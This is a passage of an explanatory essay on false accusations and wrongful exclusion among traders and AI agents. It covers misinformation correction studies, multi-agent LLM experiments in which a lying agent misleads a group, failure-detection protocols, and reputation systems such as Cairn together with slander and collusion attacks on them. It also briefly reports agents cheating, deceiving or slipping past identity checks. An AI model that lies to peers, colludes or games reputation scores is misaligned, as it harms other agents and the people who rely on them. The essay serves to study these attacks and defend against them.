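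Walter and Tukachinsky (2019), in *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation*, pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that misinformation had only a small effect after correction, with a correlation of *r* = −0.05 (equivalent to a *d* of about 0.1). By this estimate, the average corrected person differs little from someone who never heard the claim.

Such averages may not deserve much weight. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, argues that meta-analyses almost always include badly designed studies, which make their averages meaningless. Researchers also disagree about whether debunking false claims about science works on average. Chan and Albarracin (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, defend their finding that it does not against a reanalysis by critics. The American Psychological Association's consensus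 statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, takes the middle position that debunking generally reduces false beliefs without eliminating them.

Knowing when corrections work is more useful to the courier than knowing their average effect. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked better when they came from the source of the false claim, and worse when they were delayed, when the claim had been repeated several times, or when its source was credible. A withdrawal by the baker should therefore help the courier more than a correction by someone else, which is one limit on what a right of reply could achieve for him. The withdrawal should also help more if it comes before the printer repeats the story.

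According to *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, a refutation that explains why the claim was wrong works better than a bare retraction. "The neighbour had the parcel" explains the empty doorstep, whereas "the courier did not steal it" leaves the customers wondering where the parcel went. But *Debunking* found that more detailed corrections were associated with more persistence of the false belief as well as more successful debunking. It also found that corrections worked less well on people who had thought up their own reasons for believing the claim. If the florist heard the accusation and decided that the courier had always seemed short of money, news about the parcel would not address that suspicion.

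### When the false claim is an accusation

Most of this research concerns beliefs about events. People might revise their opinion of a person more easily than their beliefs about an event, or they might keep disliking someone they know is innocent.

The evidence is mixed. Ecker and Rodricks (2020), in *Do False Allegations Persist?*, found that an allegation had no lasting influence on participants' stated impressions of a person once the experimenters had retracted it. But Thorson (2016), in *Belief Echoes*, found in three experiments that negative information about politicians continued to shape attitudes toward them after a correction had effectively discredited it, even if the correction came immediately. Thorson called these remaining effects belief echoes.

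*Did he or didn't he?* reports three experiments on retracted accusations, each with about 300 American participants. Participants read a series of statements about a man called John. For some, statement 13 accused John of something immoral, and statement 15 fitted the accusation without proving it, for example by saying that his dog had been treated by a vet for a head injury. Statement 19 then retracted the accusation for some of these participants. Afterwards, everyone rated how likeable John was from 1 to 7. The table compares these ratings with those of participants who read only neutral statements.

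| Accusation | Change in likeability without a retraction | Change in likeability after a retraction |
|---|---|---|
| Had an affair with his best friend's wife | −0.74 | −0.15 |
| Kicked his dog in the head | −1.51 | −0.31 |
| Cut down his neighbours' tree | −0.69 | +0.08 |

Only the accusation about the dog still had a statistically significant effect after the retraction. But the dog and affair experiments had similar results, with about a fifth of the damage remaining in each. The accusation about the affair did less damage to begin with, so the remainder was smaller and harder to detect. An experiment with about 100 people in each group would miss a real effect of that size roughly seven times in ten. A further test confirmed that the affair experiment could not rule out a small lasting effect. The tree experiment showed no sign of a lasting effect.

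In *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates*, Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues (2024) used a more sensitive design, in which each participant judged many fictional candidates. Participants read two mock social media posts about each candidate. For some, the first post accused the candidate of misconduct and the second refuted the accusation with facts. For others, both posts were harmless. The two experiments included 437 and 517 Americans.

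Participants rated the cleared candidates lower than those whom nobody had accused. The difference shrank by about half within 30 minutes but remained two days later. If individual differences follow a bell curve, about 70% of participants gave the cleared candidates lower ratings at first, and about 61% did so after two days. The effect was larger among participants who relied more on intuition, knew less about digital media or were younger. Political orientation made no difference.

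Unclear or unexplained corrections are not enough to reconcile these findings, because Cohen and colleagues used factual refutations and Thorson's corrections succeeded in discrediting the claim. Forgetting is not a sufficient explanation either. Participants remembered accusations better than refutations after a delay, but ratings of the cleared candidates remained lower even when Cohen and colleagues counted only cases where participants later recognised all the posts correctly.

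Another possibility is that a correction changes what people say but not how they react. *Can we undo our first impressions*, an article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, describes experiments in which participants' spontaneous reactions to photographs of people still matched a first impression they no longer believed. This would fit Ecker and Rodricks' result, which covers only explicit impressions. But the lower ratings in Cohen and colleagues' experiments were explicit too, so the difference between explicit and implicit measures cannot be the whole explanation.

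How researchers ask for ratings may also affect the results. An earlier experiment used the same story about the dog but asked participants to keep updating their rating of John, and it found no lasting effect. Rating him again may have pushed participants to take the retraction into account. This and the small samples in some studies could explain much of the disagreement. A clear retraction probably removes most of the harm to people's opinion of the accused, but sometimes leaves a small part of it.

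Labeling a story "disputed" does less to restore a reputation than correcting it. *The influence of fake news on face trait learning* reports that the label had no significant effect on how participants rated the people in the stories ten minutes later.

Time can weaken a correction as well as the damage. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026) followed 6,983 people in two experiments. Fact-checks changed their beliefs at once, but the effect had largely faded within two weeks. People who saw the fact-check may have drifted back to the false belief, which would be bad for the courier, or people who didn't see it may have forgotten the claim, which would be good. The experiments also showed no durable belief echoes, and short reminders made the corrections last longer.

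### Correcting one language model

Language models can also be harder to correct than to mislead, although the evidence is more mixed than it first appears. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026), four small models from 2023 and 2024 answered 2,500 multiple-choice questions. Each model then saw the answers of six simulated peers, without reasons, and answered again. The models abandoned 62.9% of their right answers when all six peers gave the same wrong answer, and corrected 51.5% of their wrong answers when all six gave the right one.

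Qu and colleagues compare both figures with a condition in which the peers disagreed. In this mixed condition, the models abandoned 15.6% of their right answers and corrected 32.7% of their wrong ones. Unanimous peers therefore raised the first rate by 47 percentage points but the second by only 19. The mixed condition favored the right answer, however, because three of the six peers gave it while the other three each gave a different wrong one. This helped models that started out wrong and protected those that started out right, so the gap between the two increases looks larger than it would with a neutral baseline.

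| Model | Right answers abandoned: mixed peers | Right answers abandoned: all peers wrong | Wrong answers corrected: mixed peers | Wrong answers corrected: all peers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% | 95.5% | 55.6% | 98.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7% | 61.3% | 24.4% | 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8% | 79.6% | 44.0% | 59.0% |

Qwen2.5-7B followed unanimous peers almost every time, whether they were right or wrong. Its apparent resistance to correction comes entirely from the mixed condition. Gemma-2-9B rarely changed its answer in either direction, but it was more than three times as likely to accept a unanimous mistake as a unanimous correction. Qu and colleagues point out that the questions a model gets wrong at first are probably harder, so part of the remaining gap may come from the difficulty of the questions rather than how models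 treat corrections.

Asking models to reconsider after they had seen their peers' answers reduced the share of right answers they abandoned under unanimous pressure from 63.9% to 41.2%. But it also reduced the share of wrong answers they corrected from 52.7% to 33.4%, because they tended to return to their first answer. If agents treat accusations the same way, telling them to distrust the others would protect the courier only until they believed the baker's story. After that, it would make them less likely to accept a correction.

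### When the liar leaves but the testimony stays

De Marzo and colleagues found that a group could keep the wrong position after stubborn agents had left. Two later studies track how false claims spread, one through a discussion and the other through published articles.

In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) gave five agents partial views of an object being moved between containers. The agents had to work out where it ended up, and their combined evidence was always enough. Two of them had seen the final move. In some runs, one of these two lied about it while the other told the truth. Across GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5, at least three of the other four agents agreed on the right place in 72.5% of the honest runs, but in only 14.2% of the runs with a liar.

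Yan and colleagues then had the liar give its false testimony and leave before the discussion and the vote. They ran this test only with GPT-5.5. When the same agent left without testifying, the remaining four found the right answer in 93 of 120 runs, or 77.5%. When it lied before leaving, the rate was 46.67 percentage points lower, at about 31%, which was close to the result when the liar stayed and argued.

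In each round, about 70 to 72% of the agents that cited the false testimony also accepted it. By the end, 273 of the 480 remaining agents were still citing it and 197 accepted it. Keeping the liar in the network mainly spread the testimony to more agents. Removing a false accuser may therefore do little to help the target once the accusation is in the record.

However, nobody told the agents that the testimony was false, so the departure was not a correction. Two eyewitnesses contradicted each other, which gave the agents a reason to be unsure but not to prefer the liar. GPT-5.5 also ran at low reasoning effort, so it might do better at a higher setting.

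In another test, Yan and colleagues added three observers to the discussion that had seen none of the moves. The number of majorities for the false answer fell by 90%, but some majorities for the true answer were lost too, so the group became less certain rather than more accurate. That might be enough for a target to be accepted by customers who refuse only those they believe guilty, but not by customers who need to be nearly sure a partner is innocent.

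### Removing what agents can still read

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested corrections in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*. Their agents exchanged messages, kept private memories, and searched a simulated web to which they could add articles. In most tests, one agent promoted an invented claim to five honest agents for ten rounds. The 540 claims ranged from a pop group gaining a new member to mathematical impossibilities. The ten models tested accepted at most 9% of the claims when asked about them directly, but between 34% and 96% after interacting with the promoter, depending on the model and on who could talk to whom.

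When the promoter left at the fifth round, acceptance changed by less than one percentage point by the tenth round, at every level of plausibility and for both models in this test (Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B).

The articles had the largest effect. Agents running on Qwen3-8B accepted 85% of the claims when they could only search the web, 27.5% when they could only talk, and 29.8% when they could talk and remember. With memory alone they accepted 6.6%, but those agents had received no messages or articles to remember, so this result does not show that a memory of a false claim is harmless. Wiping the customers' memories would probably help the courier little if the customers could look up the accusation again the next day.

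Yu and colleagues compared two precautions that applied from the start with two corrections that began after the promoter had left, again with Qwen3-8B.

| Measure | Share of honest agents that accepted the claim | Share of claims that all five honest agents accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 81.5% |
| Labelling the original web pages as official | 83.4% | 80.0% |
| Reminding agents to think independently | 79.7% | 76.3% |
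| Adding articles that refute the claim | 57.1% | 53.0% |
| Sending a correction to every honest agent | 27.8% | 10.9% |

The most effective measure was a message from the platform to every agent. The message was certain to reach them all, whereas false articles can keep a refuting article out of the three search results an agent sees. The platform's apparent authority may also have made the message more convincing.

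The last column, which shows how often all five agents accepted the false claim, is the closest measure of exclusion. After the message to every agent, more than a quarter of the agents still accepted the false claim on average, but all five did so for only one claim in nine. A courier in that position would have lost some customers and kept others. With refuting articles alone, all five agents still accepted the false claim more than half the time.

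None of the claims accused another agent, and agents had no experience of their own to check them against, so the results apply better to accusations against a newcomer than to accusations against a long-standing partner. Qwen3-8B is also a small model. When it promoted claims to stronger models, Claude Opus 5 accepted 10% of them and GPT-5.5 accepted 31%. Yu and colleagues did not test how well corrections work on those models.

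### Believing in innocence and dealing again

None of these studies tests whether agents that have excluded a target readmit it after it is cleared. The closest is the study by Cohen and colleagues, whose participants also chose between pairs of candidates in imaginary elections. They were less likely to vote for a cleared candidate than for one whom nobody had accused, even two days later. But the votes had no consequences, and participants were not reversing an earlier refusal to support the candidate.

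A customer can accept most of a correction and still stay away. The high-stakes customer from the earlier example needs odds above 10 to 1 that a partner is good, and the baker's accusation left the courier at 3.8 to 1. Suppose this customer suspects that the baker withdrew the charge to end a quarrel, and thinks the baker was only twice as likely to withdraw it if the courier is innocent as if he is guilty. The odds rise to 7.6 to 1, an 88% chance that the courier is honest, and the customer still refuses him. The customer would return only if they thought a withdrawal was more than 2.6 times as likely if he is innocent as if he is guilty.

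When a courier has competitors, an even smaller doubt can drive away all its customers. If the correction restores the courier to 18 to 1 and an equally cheap rival has stayed at 19 to 1, a customer who simply picks the safer option will choose the rival every time. The small rating differences that remained in the experiments could therefore reduce a cleared target's trade far more than their size suggests. The hot stove effect then keeps the remaining doubt in place.

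An exclusion can outlast the belief that caused it. Ash removed people from a chat server because of false entries in a document. Deleting the entries would not have put anyone back on the server. Someone would also have had to notice that the reason for the removals was gone and let those people back in.

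## Which rules keep a false report from becoming an exclusion?

Corrections arrive late, don't reach everyone and often leave some doubt, so it is better to stop a false report before anyone acts on it. Engineers who run large groups of computers have worked on a version of this problem for more than twenty years. The computers report crashed members to each other, and the rest stop sending work to those members, so a false alarm excludes a machine that still works.

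### How computers decide that one of them has crashed

*SWIM* (Das, Gupta and Motivala, 2002) describes a four-step protocol for this task, and Uber later used it for years.

1. Each member regularly picks another and sends it a short message, called a ping, which a working machine answers automatically.
2. If no answer arrives in time, the member asks several others to ping the target and forward any answer they get.
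3. If that fails too, the member marks the target as a suspect and tells the group, but the target stays in the group for now.
4. The target can refute the suspicion by announcing that it is alive. If no refutation arrives within a time limit, the member declares the target failed, and this news spreads as well.

Suppose a working machine fails to answer 5% of direct pings, and each of three indirect checks fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all four checks fail together once in 20,000 attempts. A group of 128 machines that each check one other per second would then produce a false suspicion about every two and a half minutes, instead of about six per second with direct pings alone.

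Failed checks are not independent if the machine doing the checking is the one having problems. The University of Illinois lecture slide *Suspicion Mechanism* attributes false detections to disturbed machines and lost messages, and says indirect pings may not solve the problem. SWIM has a suspect stage for this reason.

Old suspicions could keep circulating after the suspect has answered them, so every machine has a number that only it can raise. The suspect raises its number and announces that it is alive, and this announcement overrides every suspicion with a lower number. A third machine that gets an answer from the suspect cannot clear it this way. Under the equivalent rule in the courier's network, members would ignore the neighbour and listen only to the courier.

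Versions of SWIM differ on whether a machine can still refute a report of its failure once it has been declared failed. In the version taught at the University of Illinois, "failed" overrides every other message. Tarantool, a database, keeps a member declared dead on the list for a while, partly so that it can still refute the declaration.

### An accuser that doubts itself first

The suspect stage can fail if the accuser is slow. An overloaded machine may not read the suspect's refutation before its own time limit runs out. It then declares that a healthy machine has failed, and other healthy machines may believe it. In *Lifeguard*, Dadgar, Phillips and Currey (2017) overloaded four machines in a group of 100, and healthy machines raised hundreds of false alarms about other healthy machines.

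Lifeguard is a set of additions to SWIM that makes each machine keep a score of its own condition, from 0 to 8. The machine adds a point when a ping fails or when it has to refute a suspicion about itself, and subtracts one when a ping succeeds. Machines that help with indirect checks must report back even if the target stays silent. If those reports don't arrive either, the fault is probably with the machine that requested the check, so it adds another point to its own score. A machine with a score of 8 waits nine times as long as usual for an answer, or 4.5 seconds instead of half a second.

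Lifeguard also gives the suspect more time to reply when only one machine suspects it:

wait = longest − (longest − shortest) × log(*C* + 1) / log(*K* + 1)

Here *C* is the number of other machines that have raised the same suspicion, and *K*, normally three, is the number needed to reduce the wait to its minimum. For 128 machines with the main test's settings, the formula gives these times.

| Other machines that suspect the target | Time allowed for a refutation |
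|---|---|
| 0 | 63 seconds |
| 1 | 37 seconds |
| 2 | 21 seconds |
| 3 or more | 11 seconds |

A lack of confirmations can also indicate a fault in the accuser. HashiCorp's *Making Gossip More Robust with Lifeguard* explains that a machine that has stopped receiving messages properly gets no confirmations, so its wait stays at the maximum.

The last addition, Buddy System, gives a suspect a better chance to reply. Under plain SWIM, a suspect may be slow to learn about the suspicion because each message has room for only a few updates. With Buddy System, any machine that pings a suspect must include the suspicion in the same message.

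Dadgar and colleagues tested each addition on a group of 128 members by repeatedly pausing between one and 32 of them. They counted a false alarm whenever a member declared that an unpaused member had failed.

| Version | All false alarms | False alarms at healthy members |
|---|---|---|
| SWIM | 339,002 | 1,326 |
| With allowance for the accuser's own condition | 229,574 | 436 |
| With a longer wait that confirmations shorten | 10,174 | 89 |
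| With Buddy System | 318,935 | 591 |
| With all three (Lifeguard) | 5,193 | 25 |

Buddy System barely changed the total number of false alarms because nearly all of them came from paused members. A prompt refutation doesn't help when the accuser isn't reading its messages. Among healthy accusers, Buddy System cut false alarms by more than half.

Lifeguard detected real failures almost as quickly as SWIM. The median detection time was 12.45 seconds, compared with 12.44 under SWIM, though the slowest 1% of detections took about a second longer. With shorter waits, Lifeguard detected real failures about 45% sooner than SWIM and still produced 68% fewer false alarms at healthy members. It could improve both speed and accuracy, which a longer wait alone could not do, because it also uses evidence about the accuser's own condition.

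### What a reply is worth

The traders could copy parts of this procedure. The baker could check whether its recent complaints had turned out to be right, call the courier a suspect instead of a thief, and tell him about the suspicion before telling the printer. But a crash is much easier to check than misconduct. A crashed machine cannot answer a ping, so any answer proves that the suspicion was wrong, whereas the roofer can answer every message and still keep the deposits.

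A bare denial doesn't change the courier's odds, which remain at 3.8 to 1 after the baker's accusation, because guilty traders can deny an accusation as easily as innocent ones. Suppose 80% of innocent couriers can produce a signed delivery slip and 10% of guilty ones can forge one.

| The courier's reply | Odds that he is good | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| He denies the charge, as everyone does | 3.8 to 1 | 79% |
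| He produces a slip | 30 to 1 | 97% |
| He cannot produce a slip | 0.84 to 1 | 46% |

A right of reply clears most innocent couriers in this example, but it makes things worse for the one in five who has lost the slip. A network that relies on replies therefore has to make sure, before any dispute, that honest agents get records they can show later.

Lifeguard's shorter wait after three confirmations could also backfire among traders, because SWIM is designed for machines that break but don't lie. If the three confirmations came from one attacker's accounts, or from agents repeating the baker's report, the rule would give the courier less time to answer when he needed more.

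### Comparing a report with one's own experience

Designers of wireless and file-sharing networks had to deal with false reports as well as breakdowns. In some wireless networks, devices forward each other's messages without a central station, and a device can save power by dropping messages from other devices. Other devices can report this, but a device can also send a false report about a neighbour that forwards messages properly.

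In 2004, Buchegger and Le Boudec proposed a *deviation test* in *A Robust Reputation System for P2P and Mobile Ad-hoc Networks*. An agent compares each report with its own current rating of the target and ignores the report if the two differ too much. A report that passes changes the rating only slightly. The agent also separately rates how far it trusts each source, based on how well that source's reports have matched the agent's own ratings.

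Suppose traders rate each other from 0 to 1 and ignore any report that differs from their own rating by more than 0.6. The florist, who rates the courier at 0.95, ignores the baker's claim that he deserves 0. A trader who has never used him and starts at 0.5 accepts the same claim. So the test protects the courier only among his old customers. The roofer can exploit the test by doing small honest jobs for the florist and cheating everyone else. The florist would then ignore the victims' warnings because they contradict the florist's own experience.

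A patient liar can also pass the test by keeping each report within the limit. If each accepted report moves the florist's rating of the courier a tenth of the way towards the report, a liar who always reports 0.5 below the current rating lowers it by 0.05 each time. Nine reports lower the rating from 0.95 to 0.50.

Buchegger and Le Boudec also had agents pass on only first-hand reports. The printer may then describe what it saw the courier do, but not what the baker said about it. This keeps honest agents from counting one observation many times and removes the distortions from retelling. But warnings don't travel as far, because a victim of the roofer has to tell each trader directly, and a trader whom no victim knows will hear nothing. A liar can also claim to have seen something it didn't.

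### Scores that one report cannot ruin

The *Beta score*, which Jøsang and Ismail introduced in *The Beta Reputation System* (2002), limits the damage in a different way. It estimates how likely a target is to behave well next time:

score = (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2)

The formula starts everyone with one good and one bad record, so a newcomer scores 0.5. Each new report matters less as the real record grows. Graded scores work similarly in models of indirect reciprocity, where they slowed the spread of misjudgements.

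| The courier's true record | No false report | One false report | Ten copies of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 good deliveries | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| 1 good delivery | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.15 |

A customer that requires at least 0.75 would keep the established courier after one false report but drop him after ten copies of it. The newcomer has almost no protection. Sharing only first-hand reports would leave both couriers at the values in the middle column, if nobody lies about what they saw. Giving each second-hand report a tenth of the normal weight would have the same effect here, but it would also count the reports of ten real victims of the roofer as one if they arrived second-hand.

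Many systems also let old records fade. If a record loses half its weight every three days, a false report has about 6% of its weight left after twelve days, but good records fade just as fast. A courier with 20 good deliveries who takes twelve days off returns with the equivalent of 1.25 good deliveries, and a single false report then lowers his score to 0.53 instead of 0.91. Fading therefore helps a target that keeps working and receiving fresh reports, but it leaves an agent that has been away almost as vulnerable as a newcomer.

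### Cairn under attack

Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, built a system of this kind for AI agents. Their platform, Cairn, lets an agent look up a tool, a data source or another agent before using it, and submit a rating from 0 to 1 afterwards. It combines the ratings into a Beta score that fades with a half-life of three days, then pulls the result towards 0.5 when there is little evidence:

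*c* = *n* / (*n* + 3)

final score = *c* × Beta score + (1 − *c*) × 0.5

where *n* is the total weight of the ratings after fading and *c* is the confidence. The worst possible rating gives a newcomer a Beta score of 0.33. But with *n* = 1 the confidence is only 0.25, so the final score is 0.46, barely below where the newcomer started. Cairn also shows the confidence next to the score, so an agent can tell an unrated partner from one with mixed reviews.

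This protects a newcomer from one liar but not from many. Ten such ratings would lower the final score to 0.18. If no more arrived, the score would rise back to 0.44 after nine days.

Chard and colleagues simulated several kinds of attack. In one, slanderers gave every other agent the lowest rating. Cairn condemned almost no honest agents while the slanderers were a clear minority, but nearly all honest agents as the slanderers approached half of the population. Colluding agents that praised each other and gave outsiders the lowest rating also escaped detection once they were the majority.

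The collapse is sudden because each agent's score is an average of its ratings. If 40% of raters always give 0 and the rest truthfully give 1, every honest agent's score ends up near 0.6. If 55% always give 0, those scores end up near 0.45. When the line between good and bad is 0.5, all honest agents fall below it at nearly the same share of false raters.

In the simulation, the slanderers attacked everyone. A small group that concentrated on one target could outnumber that target's honest raters much sooner. If ten of a thousand agents lied about the courier and he had had five customers lately, two thirds of his recent ratings would be false and his Beta score would be 0.35. The overall number of honest agents is therefore a poor measure of any one agent's safety.

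Ratings also need some basis other than popularity. Chard and colleagues had a language model judge three comments from each of 5,000 active agents on Moltbook. The average quality of an agent's comments had almost no correlation with its up-votes (0.03). A second model judged some of the same comments, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.85 with the first model's. Two models can share a bias, but the near-zero correlation with up-votes still suggests that votes like those in Microsoft's pile-on are weak evidence about an agent.

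### Attaching evidence and recording its source

A network could also require accusers to show the basis for a report. Cairn prompts raters for a written reason and for the strength of their evidence, with a weight of 1 for direct use and 0.5 for inspection without use. When it summarizes an agent's reputation, it checks that each rating cited in the summary exists. This keeps invented ratings out of the summary, but a genuine rating can still describe events that never happened, and a liar can claim direct use. To catch a false rating, someone has to compare it with evidence the rater does not control, such as a delivery slip or the platform's logs.

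Provenance records let a system count each observation only once, and they also help undo damage. Cairn stores all ratings in a log that accepts additions but no changes, and replaying the log reproduces every score exactly. If an operator discovered that an account had lied, it could replay the log without that account's ratings and give the victims the scores they should have had. This would fix the problem Yan and colleagues found, where false testimony kept misleading a group after the liar had left. But agents that had saved the old scores would keep using them unless they looked up the new ones, which is why Chard and colleagues advise checking again before each decision.

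A log of public ratings may not go back far enough, as Microsoft's pile-on showed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* notes that existing incident reports rely largely on public data and so leave out an agent's written reasoning and browser history, which could show where it got an idea. But these records may contain private information about the agent's owner, which would be exposed if they were shared with every trader.

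According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), a coalition of more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia and Cisco, is drafting rules under which members would disclose certain incidents and preserve detailed records of what went wrong for investigators to use. The proposal covers security incidents, so it would not help with ordinary disputes over a parcel.

### Slowing a report down

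Limits on relaying work by keeping each report from producing more than one new report on average. Suppose each trader who hears an accusation repeats it to 1.2 others on average, so it keeps spreading. If having to ask for the delivery slip first made traders repeat accusations a third less often, the figure would fall to 0.8. An accusation would then reach an average of five traders, including the first, before it died out. The same rule would stop a true warning about the roofer equally early, unless true warnings passed the check more often.

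A network can also limit how many rounds of retelling a message may go through. If each agent tells two new agents, a report reaches six agents after one round of retelling and 14 after two. But this limit works only where agents communicate privately, which they did not do in Microsoft's pile-on.

Exceptions for urgent messages would weaken these limits. Khan and colleagues propose that networks of AI agents spread safety-critical news aggressively and hold back routine updates. That makes sense for a collapsing building, one of their examples, but a false accusation can sound just as urgent, and a malicious agent would have a strong incentive to label it urgent. Khan and colleagues list trust, provenance and outdated information among the unsolved problems for such networks.

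### Giving an excluded agent another chance

Rules that delay exclusion will not catch every mistake, and the hot stove effect can make the remaining ones permanent. Chard and colleagues measured this effect by changing how simulated agents chose partners, then scoring how well Cairn identified agents that always gave wrong answers. They used the F1 score, which is 1 when a system identifies every such agent and no others.

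| How agents chose partners | F1 |
|---|---|
| At random | 1.00 |
| More often if the partner had a higher score | 0.94 |
| Only partners with a score of at least 0.5 and a confidence of at least 0.2 | 0.07 |

The strict rule did so badly because agents stopped using anyone below the threshold, so they never collected the ratings that would have shown whether those agents were reliable. It also shuts out newcomers, who start with a confidence of zero, unless they have another way to get work. Under the middle rule, agents with low scores still got occasional work. They got more as their bad ratings faded, and if they failed again, new ratings lowered their scores.

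Fading and occasional use together amount to trial readmission. Suppose two separate flags have lowered the odds that the courier is good to 0.76 to 1, and customers require 3 to 1. The network gives him a series of small jobs with the baker's error rates, so a good courier completes each without a flag 90% of the time and a bad one 50% of the time. Each clean job multiplies his odds by 1.8, so three in a row raise them to 4.4 to 1. A good courier gets through all three 73% of the time, and a bad one 12.5% of the time.

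These trials have two weaknesses. Whoever hires the courier takes the risk alone, while everybody learns from the result, so each trader would rather leave the trial to another. The traders could solve this by taking turns or by paying for lost parcels out of a common fund. Also, a clever cheat would behave during the trial, when the parcels are cheap, and steal later. In Chard and colleagues' simulation, Cairn detected 95% of the agents that behaved well for a time and then turned bad before the run ended, but it could detect them only after they had started to fail their partners.

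### Reporting to an adjudicator

These rules all let accusations circulate among the agents that will act on them. A network can instead have agents send accusations to an adjudicator, a person or body that investigates before telling anyone else. The florist then never sees the baker's verdict, so she cannot follow it. The adjudicator can also ask every customer about their own experience, which recovers the private signals that a cascade hides. It can also hear the courier's side before his customers have left.

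AI agents may need such an outlet because they cannot always stop misconduct themselves. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on mathematics problems. Cheating spread among them, and some agents tried to counter it but lacked the tools.

Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (September 2026) reported on two new hotlines where AI agents can report suspected misbehaviour by other agents. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, invites AIs to use a hotline and asks anyone else to stay away, but that request cannot keep out an impostor. His profile also lists cryptographic keys, which let an agent check that it has reached the right hotline but do not verify the sender or the accusation. The profile sets out no procedure for testing a report or hearing the accused.

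Such a procedure would be important because most reports could be wrong even if the agents were careful. Suppose agents watch each other perform a million tasks, and one task in 10,000 involves real misconduct. They report 80% of the real cases and 0.5% of the innocent ones. The hotline receives 80 true reports and about 5,000 false ones, so less than 2% of the reports are right, and an adjudicator that acted on them without investigating would mostly punish the innocent. If each report took an hour to investigate, one person would need about two and a half years of full-time work to investigate them all.

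Some reports will also be hard to understand. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (Schneier, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier published two unsolicited emails that he called "vaguely coherent". One sender said it was a Claude agent with 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10, and that identity checks had not blocked it once in twenty hours. It accused no other agent, but a hotline would have to sort through similar messages, often without being able to tell whether an AI or a person wrote them.

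An adjudicator's mistakes are also more dangerous than a trader's. If the baker wrongly drops the courier, the courier still has ten other customers, but he loses all eleven if a wrong ruling binds everyone. Ash made this kind of mistake on a small scale by removing people from a chat server because of a false list. A network could limit the danger by having the adjudicator publish its evidence and let each trader decide, but the accusation would then circulate again with an official's name attached.

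## What do safeguards against wrongful exclusion cost?

A rule that protects the courier can also protect the roofer. How much it does depends on how common offenders are and how accurate the reports are. Suppose 10 of a network's 1,000 agents are offenders, and a reporter flags 90% of the offenders and 2% of the innocent agents. This reporter is much more accurate than the baker, but it still flags about 20 innocent agents along with 9 offenders.

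| Rule for excluding an agent | Offenders excluded, of 10 | Innocents excluded, of 990 | Innocent share of those excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 9.0 | 19.8 | 69% |
| Two reports, the second a copy of the first | 9.0 | 19.8 | 69% |
| Two independent reports | 8.1 | 0.4 | 5% |
| Three independent reports | 7.3 | 0.01 | 0.1% |

Requiring a second independent report spares about 19 innocent agents and lets about one more offender through. Requiring a third lets through almost one more offender but spares only 0.4 more innocent agents. If reporters caught only half of the offenders, requiring a second report would let many more through, reducing the share of offenders excluded from 50% to 25%.

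The table leaves out the customers harmed while waiting for a second report. If only customers can report, a bad agent deals with 1.1 customers on average before the first report and 2.2 before the second, so ten offenders would have about eleven more victims. Requiring a fixed number of reports also protects busy agents less. An honest courier with 50 customers, each with a 2% chance of flagging him by mistake, has a 26% chance of collecting at least two false reports. The rule therefore has to compare the number of reports with the number of dealings, as the Beta score does.

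### Where to set the threshold

Whether a second or third report is worth its cost depends on how bad each error is. Let *p* be the chance that a target is bad, *W* the cost of excluding a good target instead of keeping it, and *M* the cost of keeping a bad target instead of excluding it. Excluding the target then has an average cost of (1 − *p*)*W*, and keeping it has an average cost of *pM*. Exclusion is the better choice when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*W*, which means when

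*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*)

Jellema (2025), in *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory*, traces an equivalent formula to the legal scholar John Kaplan, who used it in 1967 to work out how sure a court should be before convicting. Lawyers had long used ratios to compare wrongful convictions with wrongful acquittals. Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2019), in *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt*, report that Matthew Hale considered one wrongful conviction as bad as five wrongful acquittals, while William Blackstone put the number at ten and John Fortescue at twenty. In the network of 1,000, the chance that a target is bad is 31% after one report and 95.3% after two.

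| Cost of a wrongful exclusion compared with a missed offender | Threshold | Independent reports needed |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 25% | 1 |
| Equal | 50% | 2 |
| 5 times (Hale) | 83% | 2 |
| 10 times (Blackstone) | 91% | 2 |
| 20 times (Fortescue) | 95.2% | 2, by a narrow margin |
| 100 times | 99% | 3 |

The choice among the three famous ratios makes little difference here, since they all lead to the same rule. The larger disagreement is over whether a wrongful exclusion is worse than a missed offender. Jellema notes that some writers accept a low standard for measures meant to prevent future crimes, because they think it is worse to leave a dangerous person free. Traders who drop a courier are also mainly trying to avoid future losses, so this argument could apply to them.

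With a threshold of 91%, the two-report rule misses 1.9 offenders and excludes 0.4 innocent agents, a ratio of about five to one. If 100 of the 1,000 agents were bad, the threshold would still require two reports, but the ratio would be about 53 to one. A 91% threshold therefore does not ensure that the network misses ten offenders for each innocent agent it excludes. Jellema describes this as a common objection to reading Blackstone's ratio as a target for the errors a court makes.

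The formula can also mislead if *W* and *M* include the harm of errors but not the benefits of correct decisions. In an example that Jellema takes from the legal scholar Lillquist, a wrongful conviction scores −10, a wrongful acquittal −1, a correct conviction +1 and a correct acquittal 0. A wrongful acquittal is then two points worse than a correct conviction, which lowers the threshold from 91% to 83%. Other reasonable scores give thresholds from 55% to 95%, even when a wrongful conviction remains ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal.

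According to Pi and colleagues, American courts often quote Blackstone's ratio but refuse to give jurors a number. A program that excludes agents automatically, however, has a threshold even if its designer never weighed wrongful exclusions against failures to exclude.

### Who pays for each error

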